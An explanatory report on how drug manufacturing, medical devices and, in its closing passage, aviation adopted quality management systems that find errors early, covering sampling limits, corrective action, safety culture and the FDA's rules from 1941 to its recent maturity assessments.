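# How long safety-critical industries took to adopt quality management systems that find errors early

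## What is a quality management system, and when has an industry adopted one?

A quality management system is the set of documented routines an organisation uses to set requirements for its work, detect departures from them, correct their causes and review whether the corrections worked. Drug manufacturers, airlines and operators of nuclear power stations all run such systems today. At first they followed rules about particular practices and inspected the result. They later added routines for finding their own errors, within months in a few cases and over decades in others. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now look to this history for guidance about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

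How long an industry took to adopt a quality management system depends on what counts as adoption. A factory can have extensive written procedures and still learn about its mistakes from customers.

### From inspection to management

Quality control means checking finished or part-finished work and rejecting what fails. Quality assurance means the activities that give people confidence in the process behind the work. In drug plants, different staff usually handle the two, according to *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations* (2006), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). (CGMP stands for current good manufacturing practice, the legally required minimum controls for making medicines.) Quality control staff test incoming ingredients, containers and labels, check that the process stays within its limits, and decide whether to release each batch.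 Quality assurance staff approve procedures, review records, carry out audits and look for trends. The FDA defines quality management, the level above both, as accountability for making the whole system work, and it expects senior managers to be accountable.

Statistical quality control began at Western Electric, a telephone equipment maker, where the physicist Walter Shewhart drew the first control chart in 1924. A worker measures a few items from each hour's output and plots their average on a chart with two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the long-run mean. A point between the limits reflects ordinary variation, and Shewhart advised leaving the machine alone. A point outside them suggests a particular cause, such as a worn tool, that someone should find. The chart can show that a machine is drifting before it makes anything an inspector would reject.

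W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who had edited Shewhart's lectures, taught these methods to Japanese engineers and executives from 1950. He attributed most defects to the way managers had organized the work, so he considered quality a job for managers as well as inspectors. U.S. manufacturers relied mainly on inspection until the mid-1980s, when competition from Japan led many of them to return to Deming's teaching.

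The US Department of Defense had reached a similar idea as a buyer. After the Second World War it had many separate product specifications and wanted assurance that suppliers were making good products deliberately. In 1959 it issued MIL-Q-9858, which Quality Digest, a trade magazine, describes as the department's first quality system requirement. Government staff would replace some of their detailed inspection of products with evaluation of the contractor's procedures. The six-page text, NPFC's *Quality Program Requirements* (1959), required each contractor to set up a quality control system, subject to surveillance by a government representative.

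In 1987 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 9001, a general standard that a company in any industry can follow and that outside auditors certify. In the mid-1990s the Department of Defense dropped its own standard and told staff to use ISO 9001 or something comparable, according to slides from its logistics agency, the DLA. OTS's *Die wichtigste Qualitätsnorm der Welt ist neu* (2026), a release from Austria's standards body, reports that the standard now has more than a million certificates in 189 countries. ISO published a new edition on 16 September 2026, the first full revision in a decade, according to ANSI's *First Full Revision of ISO 9001 in a Decade Now Available* (2026). The new edition puts more weight on leadership, quality culture and ethical behaviour. A certificate shows that an auditor found the required routines in place, but it is weaker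 evidence that those routines find errors.

### One mislabelled batch in two plants

An invented example shows what the routines add. A factory packs one drug in two strengths, 5 mg and 10 mg. On Monday the line packs 10 mg tablets, and part of a roll of 10 mg labels is left beside the machine. On Tuesday the line packs 100,000 bottles of 5 mg tablets. When a roll runs out, an operator loads the leftover one by mistake, and 1,000 bottles, or 1% of the batch, are labeled 10 mg. A patient who takes tablets from one of those bottles gets half the intended dose.

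Suppose first that the plant only inspects finished goods. An inspector draws 20 bottles at random and reads the labels. If a share p of the batch is defective, each bottle has a chance of 1 − p of being sound. The chance that all n bottles in the sample are sound is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of catching at least one defect is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of the labels in a batch are wrong and an inspector checks 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. The other 82% of the time, the inspector sees 20 correct labels and releases the batch.

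| Share of bottles with the wrong label | Chance of a catch, 20 bottles | 100 bottles | 300 bottles | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

Sampling is good at finding common faults but bad at finding rare ones. The sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty bottle is roughly three divided by the defective share, so a fault ten times rarer needs about ten times as many bottles. The formula also overstates the inspector's chances. It assumes a random draw from the whole batch, but the wrong labels came from one roll and sit together in one stretch of the run, so an inspector who takes 20 bottles from the end of the line may have no chance of finding one. It also assumes that the inspector never misreads a label. If inspectors notice a wrong label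 only 80% of the time, the 18% chance of detection falls to about 15%.

Checking every bottle would solve the problem for labels, since reading a label does no damage. It does not help with faults that only a destructive test reveals. For example, a laboratory has to open a sealed vial to test it for bacteria. Sampling the room around the vials also has limits. In its 2004 guidance on sterile drugs, the FDA warns that low levels of contamination are particularly difficult to detect and tells manufacturers to watch for trends over time as well as single bad results.

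If the inspector in the first plant finds a wrong label, the staff sort or scrap the batch and carry on. Nobody investigates how the roll got there, so inspection has the same 18% chance of catching the next mix-up. On average, four or five such batches would reach pharmacies before inspection caught one.

The second plant has a quality system. Some of its safeguards are ordinary legal requirements, and the first plant could not lawfully operate under US rules. The US regulations, published online in the eCFR, require manufacturers to store the labels for each strength separately, inspect the line for leftover material immediately before use, and reconcile the number of labels issued, used and returned, in addition to visually checking a sample of finished units.

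On Tuesday the line inspection fails, because the person doing it overlooks the roll. The reconciliation catches the error. The storeroom issued 100,000 labels for 100,000 bottles and 1,000 came back, yet every bottle has a label on it. Staff must evaluate a gap like that when it falls outside narrow limits, which the plant derives from its past runs. The count covers the whole batch, so it does not depend on anyone drawing a bad bottle. (Plants that use certain kinds of label may skip it if electronic equipment examines every one, which would have caught the first wrong bottle.)

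A supervisor then stops the batch from leaving and opens a nonconformance record. A nonconformance is a recorded departure from a requirement, whether or not it caused harm. The record lists the batch, the time, the size of the gap and the people who were on the line. The next step is corrective and preventive action (CAPA), which the FDA divides into three kinds of work. One is remedial correction, in which staff sort the bottles in hand, relabel the bad ones and examine them again.

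Corrective action deals with the cause. A good investigator asks why the roll was within reach, rather than stopping at "operator error" and sending the operator for retraining. The operator who inspects the line may also be under pressure to restart it, and the two labels may differ by a single digit. The plant then has a second person clear the line and prints the labels for the two strengths in different colours. The investigator also checks other batches from the same line for earlier mix-ups that were missed. Preventive action applies the same fixes where nothing has gone wrong yet, such as on the plant's other packing lines.

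The next step is the effectiveness check, which is easy to skip because the problem already feels solved. Before making the change, the plant decides how to measure success, for example by counting leftover labels at the next 50 changeovers. If rolls still turn up, the investigator had the wrong cause or the wrong remedy, and the plant reopens the record.

The company checks its other routines through two less frequent ones, audits and management reviews. At planned intervals, an auditor from outside the packing department watches a changeover and compares it with the written procedure and the signed forms. In the management review, senior managers go through audit findings, complaints, trends and overdue actions, and decide where to spend money. They might buy label scanners for every line, or accept a slower packing schedule. The FDA recommends holding these reviews more often while a system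 is new.

The FDA's guidance also compares these elements with the US drug rules, whose main form dates from 1978. The rules include one on discrepancy investigations but none on leadership, internal audits or preventive action. A manufacturer could therefore comply by keeping good records and investigating discrepancies, yet have no routine for examining its own organisation.

### Checklists, near misses and safety culture

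A compliance checklist is a list of required items whose presence someone verifies, whether or not they reveal errors. The line clearance form in the example can be a checklist item or part of a quality management system, and it looks the same either way. An auditor using a checklist confirms that the form exists and is signed. To find out whether the system works, the auditor would ask how many leftover rolls the inspections found last year and what changed as a result. A plant that recorded no nonconformances in twelve months would score perfectly on the checklist, but an experienced quality manager would suspect that people had stopped recording them.

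Much of the information a quality management system needs comes from people who could easily keep quiet. Suppose the operator on Tuesday notices the old roll, throws it away and loads the right one. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. No bottle is mislabeled and the label count balances, so neither the inspector nor the clerk will learn of it. The plant finds out about the weakness in its changeovers only if the operator reports the near miss, which may well mean admitting their own mistake.

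Protected reporting is meant to make that admission safe by protecting people who report errors from most punishment. *Safety Culture*, Hudson's paper for a 1999 workshop on human factors, lists the traits that the psychologist James Reason says support safety. In an organisation with these traits, people report errors and near misses, trust that they will be treated fairly, and know which behaviour is acceptable and which is not. Managers keep up with the true state of the operation, draw the right conclusions from what they hear, and make large changes when needed. Authority can shift away from the usual hierarchy. *The case for change*, a paper on aviation workers, repeats a related point from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for aviation, that staff share information according to what they believe is safe to share. The FDA applies a similar principle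 to whole companies. Its policy is that inspectors do not read or copy the reports of a manufacturer's internal audits.

Protecting people who report errors makes error counts harder to interpret. When the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson compared hospital units in the 1990s, units where nurses could speak openly reported far more errors than those under strict hierarchies, with about a tenfold gap between the extremes. This was probably because staff in the open units were more willing to report mistakes, not because they made ten times as many. A rise in reports can mean that safety is getting worse or that staff are being more honest, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

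Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine whether people raise problems and whether managers act on them. The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations by how they treat information. In pathological organisations, people hide information and punish those who report it. In bureaucratic ones, they tolerate those who report problems but may ignore what they say. In generative ones, they look for bad news and train people to report it. Hudson, who studied oil and gas companies, added two stages and renamed the middle one, making a five-stage scale. The last column applies this scale to the leftover roll.

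| Rung | How the organisation treats safety | What happens to the leftover roll |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | People care more about not being caught than about safety | The operator hides it, and a supervisor who found out would punish the operator |
| Reactive | Managers act after something has gone wrong | The plant retrains the operator after a pharmacist complains |
| Calculative | Systems exist, and staff apply them mechanically | Someone signs the form, and a chart of label counts goes unread |
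| Proactive | Managers look for the next problem | A supervisor asks about changeovers before any mix-up occurs |
| Generative | Everyone takes part, and workers have real authority | The operator reports the roll and helps redesign the changeover |

The calculative rung matters most for dating adoption, because an organisation can meet every formal requirement for a quality system and still be no higher than this rung. The UK Flight Safety Committee (UKFSC) describes staff at this level as following the procedures without necessarily believing that they matter. In a talk for Safe Work Australia, Hudson said that collecting a lot of data is still a way of waiting for trouble. But Hudson thinks organisations cannot skip this rung, because a proactive company uses the same systems and also believes in them. A regulator can compel a company to install procedures but has much less power over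 what people do with the information. Hudson argues that regulators who hold companies to the letter of the law can obstruct the last steps up the ladder, which often involve dropping specialist staff and paperwork that the law demands.

Organisations also regress. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* (2017) repeats Hudson's warning that success often causes this, because managers see accident figures improve, decide the problem is solved, and cut the effort that produced the improvement.

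The ladder is better as a description than as a proven theory. Hudson reports that the five-level table reliably distinguished between oil and gas organisations, but the 1999 paper gives no accident counts to show that moving up a level prevents accidents. The Keil Centre in Edinburgh drafted another five-level scheme in 2001, and the FDA has since drawn up five-level scores for drug plants.

### Dating adoption

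A written quality system and a working one can arrive years apart, so this report divides adoption into three stages, each with its own date. The *first rule* is the earliest binding rule about how an industry must carry out its work, such as a legal duty to store labels separately. Rules about the finished product don't count. The *system requirement* is the first rule or official standard that calls for a whole quality system, with investigation, correction and review. *Working detection* is the first good evidence that the system finds failures before they cause harm.

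The triggering harm is the accident or series of accidents that moved people to demand the first rule. We measure three intervals, from that harm to each of the other dates. An industry can be quick on one and slow on another. For example, legislators can pass a rule within months of a disaster, while the habit of reporting near misses may take a generation to form.

Working detection is the hardest of the three to show. In the label example, good evidence would be records showing that the plant's own checks now find mix-ups that pharmacists used to find, along with a fall in the number that reach patients. More reports, audits or certificates would not be enough. The date given for working detection is when somebody gathered the evidence, so a system may have worked for years before then. Whether such systems prevent harm across whole industries is still disputed.

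It can also be unclear whether an industry meets the system requirement, as with the US drug rules. Before writing the 2006 guidance, FDA staff compared the 1978 rules with modern quality standards and found that the rules shared the same principles but left some elements of a full system unstated. Joe Famulare, then acting deputy director of the FDA's compliance office, said in BioPharm International's *Manufacturing quality systems guidance spurs improvement* that the original regulations "didn't express a lot about quality management". The guidance describes a complete system but is not binding. The adoption date is 1978 if most of the parts are enough, or 2006 if one official document must describe the whole system, so the choice of definition alone changes the date by 28 years.

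The choice of starting event can matter just as much. MIL-Q-9858 is dated 9 April 1959, but no single disaster prompted it. The Department of Defense took about 14 years if we count from the end of the Second World War, whose lessons the standard was supposed to apply, and about 17 if we count from American entry into the war. Counting from Shewhart's first chart gives 35 years, but that measures how long a useful method was available rather than how long people took to respond to harm.

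Hindsight tends to make an industry look faster to adopt a quality management system than it was. A historian who knows which disaster led to a law will naturally measure from that disaster. People at the time may have seen smaller accidents of the same kind for years, but these are left out because they produced no law. A report can partly correct for this by giving two intervals, one from the earliest well-documented harm of the same kind and one from the harm that lawmakers cited.

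Adoption dates also differ between countries. A rule binds only the companies under one government, and regulators elsewhere may adopt it years later or already have something stricter. Even an international standard can have several dates. ISO published the new ISO 9001 in September 2026, the German edition is dated November, and certified companies have until September 2029 to switch, according to DIN's *Neue ISO 9001 macht Qualität noch deutlicher zur Führungsaufgabe* (2026). Sources can also disagree about when a standard ended. The DLA's slides date the cancellation of MIL-Q-9858 to 1995, while the Department of Defense's *MIL-Q-9858A (Amendment 3), Military Specification* (1995) schedules it for October 1996. A one-year difference hardly matters over decades, but it matters a great deal when the claim is that a sector moved in months, so short intervals should be reported with the country,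 the starting event and the kind of date.

For some industries, nobody has yet produced good evidence that error detection works. In these cases we give a minimum interval, which is the number of years from the triggering harm to the present.

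## How long did drug manufacturing take?

The FDA imposed detailed manufacturing controls on one drug in 1941, within months of a mass poisoning. It issued general rules for making medicines in 1963, and in 2006 it finalised guidance describing a whole quality system for drug plants. The guidance is still advisory, so a company can lawfully use a different approach.

### The Winthrop tablets

Congress had already passed two laws that touched on manufacturing. From 1902, the first required makers of vaccines and serums to hold a licence and accept inspections, after a diphtheria antitoxin contaminated with live tetanus bacteria killed at least 12 children. The second, the 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, came after a company dissolved a new drug in a poisonous relative of antifreeze and killed 107 people, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *A Brief History of the GMPs* (2001).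 It required companies to show that a new drug was safe and that their manufacturing methods, facilities and controls were "adequate". FDA historian Junod recounts in *God, Motherhood and the Flag* (2004) that the agency did not give companies a set of questions for judging adequacy until after the next disaster.

That disaster began at the Winthrop Chemical Company of New York. Time reported that in December 1940 the firm shipped 410,000 tablets of sulfathiazole, a drug for bacterial infections, that it had accidentally mixed with phenobarbital, a strong sedative. Several days later a doctor complained that the pills had made a patient dangerously drowsy, and the company's chemists found the mistake. The tablets carried a batch number, MP029, so the company had a way to trace them, but it did not promptly tell the FDA. Press reports of a nationwide search date from the end of March 1941,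 about three months after the complaint. US Deadly Events' *Sulfathiazole Winthrop Poisoning*, a compilation of news reports and later histories, quotes the FDA's commissioner as saying that Winthrop had not satisfactorily explained its silence. By 2 April searchers had recovered 280,000 tablets.

The number of deaths is uncertain. The American Medical Association's journal counted 17 possible deaths by 7 April, while a much later reference book gives at least 82. The FDA's chronology gives a combined total of nearly 300 deaths and injuries. Winthrop pleaded guilty and paid a $15,800 fine, according to the court notice in FDA's *Adulteration and misbranding of sulfathiazole*.

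Ordinary inspection could probably have prevented this. A textbook quoted by US Deadly Events says that the tablets in one lot contained an average of 350 mg of phenobarbital and no sulfathiazole, when 100 to 150 mg is enough to put someone to sleep. Sampling often misses rare faults, but if nearly every tablet in a lot is wrong, a chemist who tests one will find the error. The three months of silence were a different kind of failure, because the company knew about the error but had no working routine for telling the people who needed to know.

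FDA investigators found many weaknesses in Winthrop's plant and serious irregularities in its recall. The agency then required detailed controls on sulfathiazole production at every company that made the drug, including Winthrop. It also added its first questions about manufacturing controls to new drug applications. The historian John Swann, who worked at the FDA, traces modern manufacturing standards to this episode.

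Controls on one drug could not prevent a company's mistakes with its other products. Time's *Impure Drugs* describes Winthrop in trouble over two other products, a sugar solution and the distilled water used in it. The FDA said the company had sent out about 95,000 ampoules and packages containing mould and fever-causing substances.

### From the 1962 law to year-long inspections

During the 1950s, FDA inspectors checked whether companies were using the controls they had described in their applications. Arthur Beebe, who worked at the agency for forty years, recalled that inspectors attracted suspicion if they came back from a two-week trip without a seizure or two. For some drugs, the government did the final inspection itself. From 1941 for insulin and 1945 for penicillin, manufacturers sent the FDA samples from every lot and waited for permission to release it. The FDA later extended this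 to all antibiotics, and had dropped it by 1983.

The general duty to follow good manufacturing practice (GMP) came from a law that Congress passed mainly for other reasons. Thalidomide, a sedative that the FDA had never approved, caused severe deformities in thousands of newborns outside the United States. Better manufacturing would not have prevented this, because the drug itself was harmful. But the scandal built support in Congress for the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which required companies to prove that their drugs worked. According to FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments*, the same law established GMP and gave the agency more access to companies' production records. The FDA published the first GMP rules on 20 June 1963 (Federal Register, 1963).

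Many companies could not comply. One FDA official argued that the only solution was to extend lot-by-lot certification from antibiotics to every drug. His colleague Al Barnard strongly disagreed. Barnard thought certification did no more than any other system to ensure a perfect drug supply. He wanted inspectors to stay at a plant long enough to learn how it operated and whether it could repeat its process consistently. His idea became the Intensified Drug Inspection Program. The inspections' stated purpose was to bring a firm into compliance or put it out of business, and some lasted nearly a year.

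The courts supported the FDA. Beebe helped develop the first case in which a court granted an injunction solely because of GMP violations, against a company that made more than 160 drugs. The company could not distribute them again until it showed that it was following the rules. Gerald Vince, who coordinated the intensified inspections, recalled the first seizure made on the same grounds, which the company challenged on appeal and lost. After these cases, the FDA could act against a drug because of how a company had made it, without first finding a defective tablet.

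The people Junod quotes disagree about how well this worked. Vince thought the programme was probably right but overdone, since inspectors also spent months looking for minor faults in acceptable plants. Richard Williams, a former FDA official who had moved to the drug company Richardson-Merrell, wanted strict enforcement because his company was trying to comply and he hoped its competitors would have to as well. But he found many inspectors could not answer his questions about the rules. Beebe agreed that too many of them treated their own interpretation as final. Paul Hile, a former associate commissioner, saw a longer-term problem. The FDA had previously left companies to find out what the law required, and now it was telling them how to run their business. A company that waits for an inspector's list has less reason to build its own routine for finding faults.

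Beebe also said that the big drug problems came after the GMP rules. Quality may have fallen, but it seems at least as likely that inspectors with new powers and more time were finding problems that already existed.

The FDA could also forget its own good practices. In the 1960s, Vince and his colleagues did not know how to judge the automated instruments arriving in drug companies' laboratories, so they took FDA laboratory staff with them on inspections. Vince said the agency then largely neglected this practice for twenty years, until managers rediscovered it in the early 1990s.

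### What the 1978 rules required

On 13 February 1976 the FDA proposed a full revision of the GMP rules. It published the final version in 1978, writing in the preamble that it had revised the rules because technology had advanced and the rules needed to be more specific. The revised rules took effect on 28 March 1979, just over three years after the proposal.

The rules set minimum standards for the methods, facilities and controls a company uses to make, pack and store drugs. The section headings in Lexaris' *21 CFR Part 211* cover staff qualifications and building design, including lighting, ventilation, plumbing and washing facilities. The same rules require companies to store labels separately and count them, which is how the mislabelled bottles in the earlier example were caught.

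The rules also require every manufacturer to have a quality control unit with defined responsibilities. This unit controls changes to procedures, so a production manager cannot make them alone. Production staff remain responsible for the quality of their daily work. The company must investigate when a batch departs from what it expected.

This covered much more than inspecting finished tablets, but it was not a complete quality system. The main text then changed little for 25 years.

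The FDA could move quickly when the hazard was obvious and the remedy was simple. After someone killed seven people in 1982 by putting cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, the FDA added tamper-resistant packaging to the GMP rules the same year. Broader revisions took much longer. In 1996 the agency proposed more detailed requirements for proving that a process works, preventing cross-contamination and handling test results outside their limits, but it had not finished them by 2001. In 2004 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal, and in 2007 the withdrawal was still on a working group's task list. The FDA chose instead to amend the rules in small steps, and it completed the first phase in September 2008, according to ISPE's *Preambles to 21 CFR Parts 210 and 211*.

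### Why the FDA reopened the question in 2002

In August 2002 the FDA began a two-year review of how it regulated drug manufacturing. Its final report, *Pharmaceutical cGMPs for the 21st Century* (2004), states that quality management had advanced significantly since 1978, particularly in other high-technology industries. The agency wanted its practices to encourage similar progress in drug plants.

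One of the newer methods was process analytical technology, which uses instruments to measure a material while a plant is processing it. Operators can then correct a batch that is starting to go wrong. Under the older approach, the plant finishes the batch, tests samples in a laboratory and throws the batch away if they fail. Other industries had used such instruments for many years.

The FDA accepted part of the blame for the delay. It had responded to the many uncertainties in drug manufacturing by controlling almost every aspect of it. According to the report, the resulting "perceived, and sometimes real, regulatory hurdles" often made companies reluctant to change their processes and equipment.

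When a company applies to sell a drug, it describes its manufacturing process, and the FDA approves the process along with the product. If the company later wants to make certain major changes, such as to the drug's specifications or bioavailability (how much of the drug reaches the patient's bloodstream), it has to file them and wait for approval.

Suppose a plant's investigators trace crumbling tablets to an old dryer and want to replace it with a different type. If the new dryer could affect bioavailability, the company must prepare data, file the change and wait for approval. Meanwhile, it can keep using the old dryer and discard the tablets that crumble without anyone's permission. The approval system therefore makes it easier to remedy each bad batch than to remove the cause, which is the aim of corrective and preventive action (CAPA).

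There were good reasons to require approval. A new process can harm patients in ways the company's tests don't reveal, and companies are under pressure to get products to market quickly. It is hard to know how much improvement the hurdles prevented, because the FDA has no record of improvements that companies never proposed.

The FDA responded by giving more freedom to companies that understood their processes and had effective quality systems. These companies would get fewer or narrower inspections, and could manage changes to well-understood processes under their own procedures. A company could install the new measuring instruments under its own quality system, with an FDA inspection before or after. It could also get the FDA to approve a plan for the change in advance.

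Progress was slow at first. The FDA's *Pharmaceutical Quality for the 21st Century* (2007) describes a pilot for applications in which companies showed a detailed understanding of how their process affected the product. The FDA accepted eleven applications into the pilot, and by January 2007 it had received seven of them and approved two.

### The 2006 guidance and ICH Q10

The review's main result for manufacturers was the quality-systems guidance, which the FDA published in draft in 2004 and finalised in September 2006. The FDA organised it like an international quality standard, in four parts: management responsibilities, resources, manufacturing operations and evaluation. Where part of the system matches one of the 1978 rules, the FDA cites the rule, so companies can see which elements the law requires. The guidance's basic principle is that companies should build quality into a product,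 because "testing alone cannot be relied on".

The FDA also offered an incentive. It had concluded that a manufacturer with a strong quality system and a good understanding of its process could make many kinds of changes without prior approval, and might face fewer and shorter inspections. But inspectors would still focus on compliance with the 1978 rules.

The FDA noted that many manufacturers were already setting up modern quality systems, so 2006 is too late an adoption date for them, though it is too early for companies that did only what the rules required.

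ICH, then called the International Conference on Harmonisation, develops common drug standards for Europe, North America and Japan. In November 2003 it agreed to work towards a shared pharmaceutical quality system. It produced guidelines on developing drugs (Q8) and managing risk (Q9). Q10, the guideline on the quality system itself, was still at the first step of ICH's process in May 2007. The FDA published it as guidance in April 2009.

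Q10 extends the quality system across a product's whole life, from development onwards, and makes continual improvement one of its purposes. In 2004 the FDA explained that ICH wanted the guideline to address changes after approval. Regulators needed to review fewer minor changes, and manufacturers needed to improve approved processes without long delays. Under Q10, a plant's pharmaceutical quality system includes monitoring how processes and products perform, corrective and preventive action (CAPA), and a procedure for evaluating and implementing changes. Like the 2006 document, Q10 is not binding in the United States.

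| Step in the United States | Date | Time since previous step | Time since December 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA requires controls on sulfathiazole | 1941 | Months | Months |
| Congress establishes GMP in law | 1962 | About 21 years | About 22 years |
| First GMP rules | June 1963 | Less than a year | 22½ years |
| Revised GMP rules take effect | March 1979 | Almost 16 years | 38 years |
| FDA's quality-systems guidance | September 2006 | 27½ years | Almost 66 years |
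| FDA publishes ICH Q10 | April 2009 | 2½ years | 68 years |

For drug manufacturing as a whole, 1963 is the best date for the first rule. The 1902 law covered only vaccines and similar products, the 1938 law left "adequate" undefined, and the 1941 controls began with a single drug. How long the rule took depends heavily on the starting event. It took 22½ years counting from Winthrop, the earlier case of harm from a manufacturing error, but less than two counting from the thalidomide scandal, which prompted Congress to act. The shorter figure doesn't prove that the industry reacts quickly, because it leaves out two decades in which the problem was already known.

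For the system requirement, 2006, when the FDA finalised its guidance, is a better date than 1978. The FDA reads the 1978 rules as giving the quality unit authority to create, monitor and implement a quality system, which favours the earlier date, but those rules left out too much of a whole system.

### Medical devices and Europe

Medical device makers had to have quality systems ten years before the FDA finalised its guidance for drug makers. The FDA issued GMP rules for devices on 21 July 1978, two years after Congress strengthened its powers over them. The rules then stayed almost unchanged for 18 years (Hooten, 1996, *A Brief History of FDA Good Manufacturing Practices*). During that time, some devices injured and killed people because of faulty designs, which rules about production could not prevent. When the FDA suggested adding design controls in 1990, critics said it lacked the authority,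 and Congress changed the law later that year to provide it. The FDA's 1993 proposal included almost all of the 1987 version of ISO 9001, the general quality standard. Trade was another motive, since manufacturers could use a similar standard to qualify for sale in Europe. The device industry moved to quality systems in 1996 (Pharmaceutical Technology, 2008). Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's device rule has incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality standard for devices.

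A European Commission directive of 1991 required drug manufacturers to run a quality assurance system with the active participation of managers. This binding requirement came 15 years before the FDA finalised its advice. Practices inside plants probably differed less than these dates suggest. FDA staff who compared the two sets of GMP rules for the 2002–2004 review found many more similarities than differences. One difference was that the European rules call for separate areas for maintenance workshops and for weighing materials, while the American rules call for defined areas of adequate size. Companies that sold medicines on both continents also had to meet the European requirement.

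### Scoring plants on quality maturity

These dates don't show whether plants find their errors before patients do. Apart from some statistical studies, the closest the FDA has come to checking this is its Quality Management Maturity programme, which scores how well a plant manages quality beyond the legal minimum.

The FDA began with two pilots between October 2020 and March 2022. Contractors assessed seven American plants that made finished drugs and eight foreign plants that made active ingredients. In November 2022 an advisory committee voted unanimously for the FDA to develop a full programme, according to the FDA's *CDER's Quality Management Maturity (QMM) Program* (2023). CDER is the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, which regulates most medicines. FDA staff then wrote their own questions and tried them on nine volunteer plants between June and December 2024.

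Three assessors spend up to five days with each plant, on site, remotely or both. They ask standard questions and rate each answer on a five-level scale, giving full credit only when the plant can support its answer with documents or examples. One question is how the plant uses risk management in its decisions. A plant that does not consider risk is at level 1, and one that considers it inconsistently is at level 2. Level 3 requires a systematic approach in commercial manufacturing, and level 4 extends this to every stage of a product's life. At level 5 the plant has optimised its approach at every stage.

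The questions cover five practice areas. The table shows the range and average of the nine plants' scores from *An Update on CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program* (Twum, 2026).

| Practice area | What assessors look at | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment to quality | Whether managers set quality goals, fund them and act on reviews | 2.2–4.8 | 3.8 |
| Business continuity | Backup suppliers, maintenance and plans for disruption | 2.5–4.5 | 3.8 |
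| Advanced pharmaceutical quality system | Risk management, CAPA and control of changes | 2.2–4.7 | 3.6 |
| Technical excellence | Reliable data, shared knowledge and useful new technology | 2.7–4.4 | 3.6 |
| Employee engagement and empowerment | Whether staff suggest changes and raise problems | 2.4–4.9 | 4.1 |

Scores varied more between plants than between the five areas. Plant E scored at least 4.4 in every area, and plant G never scored above 2.7. The detailed scores also show a weakness in risk management, which matters for early detection because it includes looking for failures that have not happened yet. The average was only 3.3, and seven of the nine plants scored below 3.5. Even plant B, which received a perfect 5 for continual improvement, scored 3.3 for risk management.

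The FDA tries to let companies be honest without fear of penalty, much as protected reporting does for individual workers. It does not use the assessments to judge legal compliance or support enforcement. The assessors come from its drug centre, and staff from the office that carries out GMP inspections do not take part. Afterwards the plant receives its scores, with two or three strengths and two or three possible improvements in each area. The FDA encourages the plant to choose at least one improvement, then meets with it after about three months to discuss the plan and after about six to discuss progress.

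The results from the nine plants show that the questions can distinguish between plants. They may also show that a plant can have acceptable inspections without mature management. In its 2026 call for volunteers, the FDA accepts only plants whose current inspection result requires no enforcement action. If the 2024 plants met the same condition, plant G had an acceptable inspection result but scored about half of the available points.

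But we cannot judge the industry's maturity from nine volunteers. Managers who expect a poor result have little reason to invite three assessors in for a week, so the average is probably higher than it would be for a random sample. The group was also mixed, including brand-name manufacturers, generic manufacturers and a contract testing laboratory. Scores may depend partly on the assessors, too. Twum reports that the FDA had to simplify some scoring scales because assessors applied them inconsistently. Most importantly, the scores measure practices, so they do not show that plant E catches more errors than plant G or that its medicines are less likely to run short.

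Industry groups gave the programme a mixed reception when the FDA asked for comments in late 2023. *Quality Management Maturity Scheme Questioned As US FDA Seeks Testers*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reports that companies questioned the programme's overall direction and said there were newer and better ways to predict quality and reliability. They may be right that a prediction from a plant's data would be faster than a week of interviews. Either method would still have to be checked against whether the plants it rates highly go on to have fewer recalls and shortages.

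More than five years after the first pilot began, the programme is still small and the FDA is still testing its questions. The FDA ran a second round from September 2025 to April 2026 with a shorter and clearer set of questions. It accepted applications until 13 April 2026 for a third round of up to nine plants. The FDA's web page for the programme, *CDER Quality Management Maturity*, lists the third round as the latest step and gives no results from it.

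### Why buyers do not pay for better systems

The FDA attributes the slow uptake to economics. A hospital choosing between two approved versions of a generic drug can compare their prices, but cannot easily tell which factory is more likely to have a contaminated line. A manufacturer that spends money on preventing failures therefore struggles to charge more for its product, while a competitor that meets only the legal minimum can sell for less. In 2019 a federal task force on drug shortages concluded that the market fails to recognise and reward mature quality systems, and the FDA now uses this conclusion to justify the maturity programme.

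The evidence comes mainly from drug shortages. The task force linked 62% of the drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017 to problems with manufacturing or product quality. For new shortages from 2022 to 2024, Twum attributes 42% to quality issues or manufacturing delays, 32% to increased demand and 10% to the availability of active ingredients. The two analyses may classify causes differently, so the fall from 62% to 42% does not necessarily mean that quality improved. The five categories in the newer chart also add up to only 92%, a gap too large to be explained by rounding alone.

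These figures show that quality problems often interrupt supply. They fit the FDA's explanation but do not prove it, since plants might also fail because they are old, or because the hurdles to changing an approved process have kept them from modernising. A plant can also save money by scrapping fewer batches, and a recent FDA white paper describes how companies could profit from investing in quality. If those returns were large and certain, the agency would have little need for a programme to encourage the investment.

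If the FDA is right, buyers need a way to tell which plants are better. One of the programme's goals is to recognise plants with advanced practices, and plants could eventually show that recognition to their customers. But the agency published the 2024 scores under the letters A to I instead of names, so hospitals cannot use them to choose a supplier.

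## How long did aviation take?

In April 1976 NASA, the US space agency, began running a national system for reporting aviation errors. This was less than 17 months after a plane crashed in a way that another airline's pilots had earlier narrowly avoided. US law did not require airlines to have a full safety management system, which is aviation's name for a company-wide system for identifying hazards, controlling risks, checking performance and promoting safety, until March 2018. Aircraft manufacturers have until May 2027 to do the same.

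### Learning from crashes

The first binding US rules followed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, under which the federal government began to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. Before an aircraft carries passengers, the manufacturer shows that its design meets the government's standards, and inspectors check that the aircraft matches the design. After a crash, officials work out the cause and regulators change the rules. These measures made flying much safer, but many of the lessons came only after people had died.

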